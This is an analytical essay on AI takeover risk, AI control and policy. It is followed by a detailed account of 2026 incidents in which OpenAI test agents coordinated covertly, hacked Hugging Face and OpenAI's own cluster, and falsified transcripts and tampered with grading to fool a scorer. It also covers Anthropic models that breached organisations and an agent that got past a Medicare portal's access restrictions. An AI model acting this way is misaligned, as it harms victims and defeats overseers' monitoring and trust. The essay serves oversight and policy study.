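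Problems in one part of society can also worsen problems in others. People usually correct a harmful economy through politics, and correct politics through protest, journalism and public argument. If AI systems dominate all of these at once, people may have no institution left through which to push back. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible, and might end in extinction if the economy stopped supplying what humans need to live. This could happen even if no system deceived anyone or sought power, and each did exactly what its owner asked.

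The argument is more speculative than Christiano's in one respect, since it describes a whole society over years or decades and nobody can test it in a laboratory. It also assumes that people will not use their remaining influence early enough to protect themselves, for example by spreading ownership of AI companies widely or reserving certain decisions for humans. States have made large adjustments before, including extending the vote and creating the welfare state. But they made many of them when they needed mass armies and industrial workers, and AI would weaken the bargaining power that this need gave people.

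National security tools are poorly suited to preventing gradual disempowerment, which would happen through ordinary purchases, hiring decisions and reforms, most of them legal and many of them popular. No single act would justify emergency powers, whereas a sudden takeover would involve acts that an agency might detect and try to stop, such as AI agents copying themselves to unauthorised servers. A government worried about foreign rivals would also have reasons to speed up gradual disempowerment.

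## The argument that AI will remain a controllable technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to become far more capable but remain under human control. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people can keep control without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They call AI "normal" because they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed most of life but took decades to do so.

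Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, though readers sometimes take it for a claim that AI is overrated. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. In an interview that Yascha Mounk published as *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad that people were researching them. But he expects both the good and the bad effects of AI to take decades, because he sees so many bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects on the world.

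The essay describes what its writers consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for anyone using the essay to judge national security policy.

### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone would be much more capable.

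Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. A catastrophe would still require capable systems to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep such systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting the systems' power. For example, a model that outperforms every accountant in a company still can't move money unless it has access to the accounts.

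Hacking is the obvious difficulty, because it can give an AI access that nobody has granted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took over machines they had no permission to use. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter. They now regard cyberattacks as an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out autonomously, but they don't think the same is true of every other danger. They advise identifying and defending each dangerous route rather than treating any rogue agent as inherently catastrophic.

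Persuasion is another way for an AI system to gain power without permission. The 2025 essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It discounts experiments in which a model talks people into giving a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly, so even a system that was very good at raising donations would not refute the prediction. But a system might not need to persuade people to act against their interests in order to gain power. Someone it pays to rent a server or collect a package could be acting entirely in their own interest as they see it.

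### What slow adoption can and cannot prevent

The essay distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 kinds of system that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they may be used, which slows their adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting diagnoses that doctors had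 already made.

Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

The economic evidence has so far been consistent with this view. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Slow adoption would also give voters and governments time to respond to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, before institutions stopped needing people.

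Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse or an AI's escape from a laboratory, because neither an attacker nor an agent that gets out during a test has to wait for organisations to adopt anything before doing harm. Kapoor and Narayanan made the point about misuse themselves in their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. In 2025 they had argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant" to its impact. After the summer's incidents they conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. This concession matters because the takeover argument largely concerns what happens inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has adopted much AI.

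Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in AI research to increase gradually, with no distinct moment when self-improvement begins. *At a glance*, the index of their work, lists an August 2026 article reporting early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is compatible with this, since AI can speed up research considerably without being able to direct it. But if the speed-up continues, laboratories may build dangerous systems sooner, even if hospitals and factories are slow to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply to the 2025 essay, disputes both the prediction of slow adoption and the proposed limits on the speed of progress.

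### Control without perfect alignment

People tend to discuss control of AI as a choice between trusting the system's values and having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both unrealistic as a general approach. A person who must approve thousands of actions soon becomes a rubber stamp, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. Between these extremes there are many methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

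- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. An agent that repairs a program might work on a copy, with no route to the customer database.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expects.
- A circuit breaker stops operations automatically once some measure passes a safety threshold, as on a stock exchange when prices fall too sharply.
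- Reversible actions let people undo a mistake after the system has made it.
- A simpler and more reliable AI system can check the actions of a more capable one.

None of these controls requires the system to have good aims. The essay also predicts that commercial pressure will favour control, because costly errors are bad for business. It gives the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. It adds that the opposite happened with social media, because the harm was hard to trace to any company's product.

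A further safeguard is that organisations try a system on minor tasks before giving it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory. Such testing works well against a crudely literal system, but less well against one that behaves properly whenever a test is likely, because that system would pass every trial and receive more responsibility each time. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit, and many defences do not depend on the model's honesty.

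The incidents of 2026 tested this part of the argument most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. But they maintained that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that an extra dollar spent on control would probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They agreed only partly with the many security professionals who blamed plain negligence. They see controlling increasingly capable agents as an unsolved problem that companies can keep up with only if they invest in it.

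The claim that AI will remain controllable is more conditional than it was in 2025, because it now depends on companies adopting precautions that at least one leading company neglected.

They also see the incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible before it can do serious harm. The agents were poor at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. In September, OpenAI also responded by announcing a new system for disclosing incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. However, known incidents are only the ones somebody noticed, so they can't rule out agents good enough to have escaped attention.

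Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that control will last. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026), he adds another obstacle to shutdown to those Christiano describes. People must first trace a harmful act to a rogue agent and find out who is responsible for the hardware it runs on. Joseph expects that nobody will control or be responsible for some agents. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability is a good incentive for a company that can be identified and sued, but it would do nothing about an agent without an owner.

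### What "speculative" can mean

Sceptics often call extinction from AI speculative. The word can mean that nobody has described a mechanism, that nobody has observed a case, that nobody can calculate a usable probability, or that no available policy would help. A government should respond differently to each of these claims.

Two long-standing critics of apocalyptic environmental claims argue in a Breakthrough Journal essay, written after the Hugging Face break-in, that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe before putting numbers on it. They find RAND's extinction study inconsistent because it judged that there were too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone, but that an AI system might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. They see no reason why a system that could commandeer factories to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. The criticism is fair,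 but it implies that the nuclear scenario is more dangerous than RAND judged, not that the greenhouse gas scenario is less so. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises research that makes a broader version of the claim, that social, political and physical constraints prevent AI from becoming all-powerful and that existing laws already govern its many separate applications.

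The best reply is that Carlsmith's six premises and Christiano's account of training both describe a route to takeover step by step, and neither depends on everyone dying. A sceptic can object that a particular step is improbable, which is more useful than saying that no detailed mechanism exists, because evidence can bear on it. Some of the constraints also depend on the AI itself. A law restrains the company that runs a system, so it restrains the system only as long as the company can.

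The Breakthrough essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It says the well-known incidents involved models in training or testing, under conditions that developers had designed to push them to their limits. It compares these tests to test flights, which reveal how an aircraft fails before passengers board. The comparison is only partly apt, because a test pilot's crash does not normally damage another company's premises, and these tests did. The fact that the models were unreleased is also not very reassuring if a developer's most capable systems are the ones most likely to escape control.

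The essay also denies that the agents acted of their own volition. Like Christiano, it holds that training had taught them to cheat and to hide it. They then used those tactics when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, a huge computing budget and a poorly secured test environment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, calling it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Whether the agents "wanted" anything matters little for policy, because a hospital that loses its records to an agent suffers the same harm either way.

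The Breakthrough essay goes further and calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by defining a system as misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they classify helping a malicious user as misuse.

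*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that policymakers have no usable probability for extinction from AI. A forecaster can derive a probability from similar past events, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable model of how something works. Astronomers can do some of both for asteroids, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has neither a class of similar events nor a reliable model, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, optimistic forecasting specialists and pessimistic AI experts gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100.

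A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are reliable. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second would greatly exaggerate the risk of rare disasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which of the two was better using the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They also think that forecasters of AI risk probably overestimate it, partly because people who worry about such risks are more likely to take up forecasting them.

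Their objection is ultimately about legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who want to ban the release of a model owe its developers and users an explanation, and a number based on a forecaster's intuition does not provide one.

Christiano agrees that nothing supports a precise figure, so the dispute is about what to conclude from that. Lacking an estimate does not mean that the probability is low. Governments prepare for wars and new diseases whose odds they cannot calculate, and they justify the cost by explaining how the harm could happen. The argument from consent also applies in the other direction, because people who consider the danger real have not agreed to let private companies expose them to it.

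The 2025 essay also defines a risk as speculative, in a technical sense, if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. The risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, was speculative in this sense until better measurements resolved the question. Under this definition, though, the fact that a risk is speculative is a reason to investigate it quickly. The AI Futures Project objects to setting such risks aside as a category and then giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to make better evidence a major goal, so the practical dispute is over what to do in the meantime.

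Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, would not help. Examples are licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but it had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are public, and the costs keep falling. In their reply to Thompson, they put the gap between the best systems and widely available ones at a few months at most. Enforcement would therefore have to become steadily more intrusive to have any effect.

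This is a strong argument against trying to keep a capability from everyone indefinitely. It is weaker against temporarily restraining the few companies at the frontier, since they would be the first to encounter a dangerous system. A few months could be enough to repair a vulnerability or finish a safety test, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that delaying a release can give defenders time to prepare.

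Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. He considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects AI to mediate all the information people receive. His argument is about which danger is greater, so it doesn't exactly fit any of the four meanings. It is closest to the objection about policy, since a government that let only a few firms build advanced AI would create the concentration he fears. But concentration can be a real danger without making takeover less likely, and more developers means more places where someone could lose control of a system.

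Others would deal with different problems first. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued that researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first. In September 2026, Brookings asked scholars from across its programmes two separate questions, whether the threat was real and whether regulation could prevent it, and collected their responses in *Is the AI existential threat real*.

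### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, as an alternative to nonproliferation. When worms began spreading through the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and distributed fixes faster. Automated tools that found flaws far faster than any human were freely available, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

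In the same way, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials would protect against a biological attack, whether a person or an AI designed the pathogen. Resilience therefore depends very little on a government's reach. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by an AI agent, whether a domestic or a foreign company made it, and the government does not have to know in advance where the danger will come from.

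Resilience has two serious limitations. It helps against what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where recovery is possible, but strict loss of control is by definition unrecoverable, so resilience can only make it harder to reach. The cyber defence that resilience relies on may also be deteriorating. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders. By September 2026 they considered it plausible that agents would upset that balance, and wanted urgent action despite being uncertain.

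Resilience, the policy Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, is also hard to carry out. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, and they admit that the US federal government does not do this well. They suspect that emergency action against AI companies appeals to officials partly because a president can order it alone.

### The objection to treating AI as a security matter

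Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary democratic procedures. Many national security powers have all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every measure with these features, but they think each feature requires a stronger justification.

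Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself secret access to private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Had the restrictions lasted, the government would have weakened the security it now wants to protect. They concede that the public has accepted broader powers in other cases, such as surveillance after terrorist attacks with dynamite.

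Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. In August 2026 Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that a White House AI framework had drawn criticism from both sides of the debate over regulation. There is a case for some secrecy, because a published test can help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But someone outside the agency must still be able to check the results.

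Security rules may also favour the largest firms. TVW reports that some sceptics fear talk of doomsday will lead to regulations that only technology giants can easily satisfy. A licence that takes a year and a large legal department to obtain would protect incumbents whatever its purpose. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying rules only to developers that spend very large sums on training, though those developers would still have the closest ties to the state.

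The Hugging Face break-in gave the critics an awkward example. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company used a Chinese model to defend itself because the safeguards on American models got in the way. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says the Trump administration had made limits on the models' cyber abilities a condition of their release. The limits were meant to stop attackers, but they hindered a defender, and the capability was still available from a Chinese model. One case does not show that such limits do more harm than good overall. A government could keep them and exempt verified defenders, provided it arranged this before an attack.

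Describing AI as a decisive weapon could also start a race, because it gives rival states a reason to build AI faster and to regard caution as weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race as nuclear weapons did. A reactor accident mainly harms the country that allowed it, so each government has its own reason to insist on safety. The comparison works well for an AI system that misdiagnoses patients, but an agent that escapes can attack computers in any country within minutes. Part of the harm then falls on foreigners, so a government acting alone may take too little care.

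### What the sceptics would have governments do

Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. These include more research on risks, greater technical expertise in government, transparency requirements for developers, mandatory incident reporting, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. After the 2026 incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended clear liability for companies whose agents cause harm, investment in control, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They described such standards as a key way to "pace the frontier", the phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used in calling for slower development.

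People who fear an AI takeover also want much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both sides support. In May 2026 they said the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of them. Christiano wants to spend time on security and risk management, which is also compatible with their programme. The Breakthrough essay also says developers and governments must account for the real risks, but it predicts that the necessary measures will be less sweeping than the debate suggests.

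The two sides disagree about who should have access to powerful AI and how fast companies should build it. The disagreement was already public in the summer of 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described two open letters, one stressing the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of development. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and several competing regulators, because concentration would create single points of failure. They acknowledge that if they are wrong about the technology, these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing the policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

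## The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realise that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July. People on both sides of the argument about AI takeover now cite the attack, partly because it is so well documented.

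Two long accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. That reasoning is the main evidence for what the agents "believed" or "wanted".

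### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task, an agent proves that it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

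ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Even so, some agents had budgets that let them keep trying for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

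### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a message in a shared software store, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board and going online without permission.

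On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. It continued until the agents' traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and started again with an empty store. But the people in charge of incident response had not understood why the message board mattered, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

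Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. The first note came 60 days before the break-in and the June alert 14 days before. A legal duty to report serious incidents might not have helped, because the staff who would have reported it did not think the incident was serious. The duty would have had to apply to something anyone could see, such as an agent gaining administrator rights. Schelling made the same point about attaching threats to visible acts.

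### The attack

Late on 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and found that it could leave messages in the names of folders in the new store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI did not check how agents obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to deceive that scorer.

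On 9 July an agent with a large budget began assigning work to hundreds of others. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify records of their own actions or tamper with the grading. Some experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, so recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to volunteer.

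The group turned to Hugging Face because agents hoped that records of earlier test runs stored there would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly online, and posted them on the message board. Early the next day the same agent made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

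At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all 11 main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, but they could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring had first revealed the intrusion and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

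On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems. Investigating staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI identified its agents nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

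The alert on 19 July concerned a second intrusion, into OpenAI itself. Agents had escaped the store's software and gained full control of the cluster of machines connected to it. In a separate run, agents from a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain administrator access again. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

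In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) considers the intrusion into OpenAI more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the intrusion because the period OpenAI let them examine ended on 13 July. OpenAI said it chose that date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. As a result, the public has only OpenAI's word for how its agents took over part of its own infrastructure.

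### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents they examined that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or the records of other runs. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The damage to Hugging Face was the same either way, but an agent that learns to fool the scorer could defeat the whole test, rather than the one task that a stolen answer defeats.

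Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, although the email would have been sent from a machine that agents had hacked. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

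At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in falsifying their transcripts. About 7% succeeded on a small scale, making the log show one command while they ran another. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had also agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information, and they acknowledged that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry about discouraging other companies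 from inviting investigators, whereas an official with a legal right of access would not need an invitation.

### Two readings of the attack

Christiano reads the agents' behaviour as following most of the course of a takeover attempt, and his account explains well how it arose. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating, probing of forbidden systems and serious unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded these behaviours, which is the mechanism Christiano describes. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs against it instead gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward.

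His reading also fits the agents' ability to organise. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she went into the investigation expecting a few separate escapes, or perhaps several helpers of one original agent. She found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had formed large teams. She calls the attack a major warning shot that may be the last.

The idea that AI systems want to survive or gain power is less good at explaining what the agents did with their access. They were still trying to pass a test, and some crashed their own runs to gather information for the others. But this willingness to make sacrifices for the group is not very reassuring, because a real takeover attempt would also depend on agents cooperating.

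Sceptics attribute the attack to badly set tests and weak security, and several facts support this view. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to join the board. OpenAI also restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said in Fortune (2026) that his main lesson was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

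OpenAI has since repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference. They might still not have been enough, because a single agent made each crucial discovery and the others copied it. If each agent had been a hundredth as likely to attack, about seven would still have attacked, instead of 700. However, this calculation treats the agents as independent, which they were not, and a smaller group might never have begun attacking.

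Bad tests explain why agents looked for a way to cheat, but not why more than 90% of those already active on the board joined an attack on another company, or why so many did work that could not help their own score. Weak security also only partly explains the escape, since OpenAI had blocked the June route and the agents found another flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. A developer's safety therefore cannot depend on never setting an impossible task by accident.

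OpenAI accepts part of each reading. It calls the behaviour misaligned, and also says the combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents was rare and unexpected. Neither reading shows how much one incident should change estimates of the risk of takeover.

The agents lacked an aim beyond the test and lasting independence from the developer, both of which a takeover would require. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure, which is a step towards seeking power, but they sought these things to cheat. The agents kept files and ran commands on outside machines, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's computers and on budgets OpenAI had set. When most of the runs ended on 12 July, the attack faded. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of models, although it found and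 stopped one more version on 29 July.

The agents achieved a limited kind of continuity. Later agents used messages, tools and stolen keys left by agents that were no longer running, and erasing the first message board did not prevent a second. This is still very different from a model copying itself to computers that its developer cannot switch off.

### Australia: a government outside the developer's country

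Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the intruder on its own, but the victim in Australia, a government, learned what had happened from the developer.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending got past access restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent visited three government websites and opened private files containing general Medicare data. UA.News, citing The Guardian, instead lists Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

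OpenAI discovered the breach in August. It told the government by emailing a low-level public inbox on 10 September, the date given in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements.

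The delays in the table are ranges because the public accounts give only the months of the breach and its discovery. Delays in the Hugging Face column start from 11 July, when agents entered the company's production systems.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| From entry to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 32 to 91 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
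| From entry to telling the victim | 9 days | 72 to 101 days |

Australia had no power to shorten either delay. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. The agent does not seem to have broken any existing Australian law. The federal police told Parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor.

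In November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that can evaluate AI models independently and impose significant penalties. It will also consider six duties for AI companies: to maintain safety controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, admit independent evaluators, publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules. It has agreed to consider, but not yet to create, an offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that neglected reasonable precautions before its model did damage.

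The timetable may have slipped. In September the government intended to introduce a bill before the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November it planned to introduce the bill in 2027, although national standards for how companies should report incidents are still due by the end of 2026.

A reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem. If the law had required companies to report within, say, three days of discovery, the government would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner, but OpenAI would still have taken at least 32 days to notice the breach. Detecting breaches sooner requires better monitoring, either by the developer or by the agencies whose websites the agents visit. The review also recommended changes on the government's side. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about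 two and a half years to about 10 hours.

The plan gives companies more reason to report, because those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is consistent with Myerson's account of deterrence. A company with nothing to gain by reporting might stay silent.

Australia will still have difficulty regulating AI systems developed abroad. It can impose conditions on companies that want to do business there, but OpenAI trains and tests its models in other jurisdictions, and an agent can enter an Australian website from any of them. To inspect a system before release, an Australian regulator would need the cooperation of the company or the US government. Marles said that one of the review's central recommendations was for Australia to engage with frontier companies. Australia has some bargaining power because both OpenAI and Anthropic want access to its market, but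 it has already refused them exemptions from copyright law, and they may be reluctant to accept further burdens.

### Anthropic's incidents and later cases

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, at least 91 days before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. In another case, its AI made 20 visa applications on a live US State Department website.

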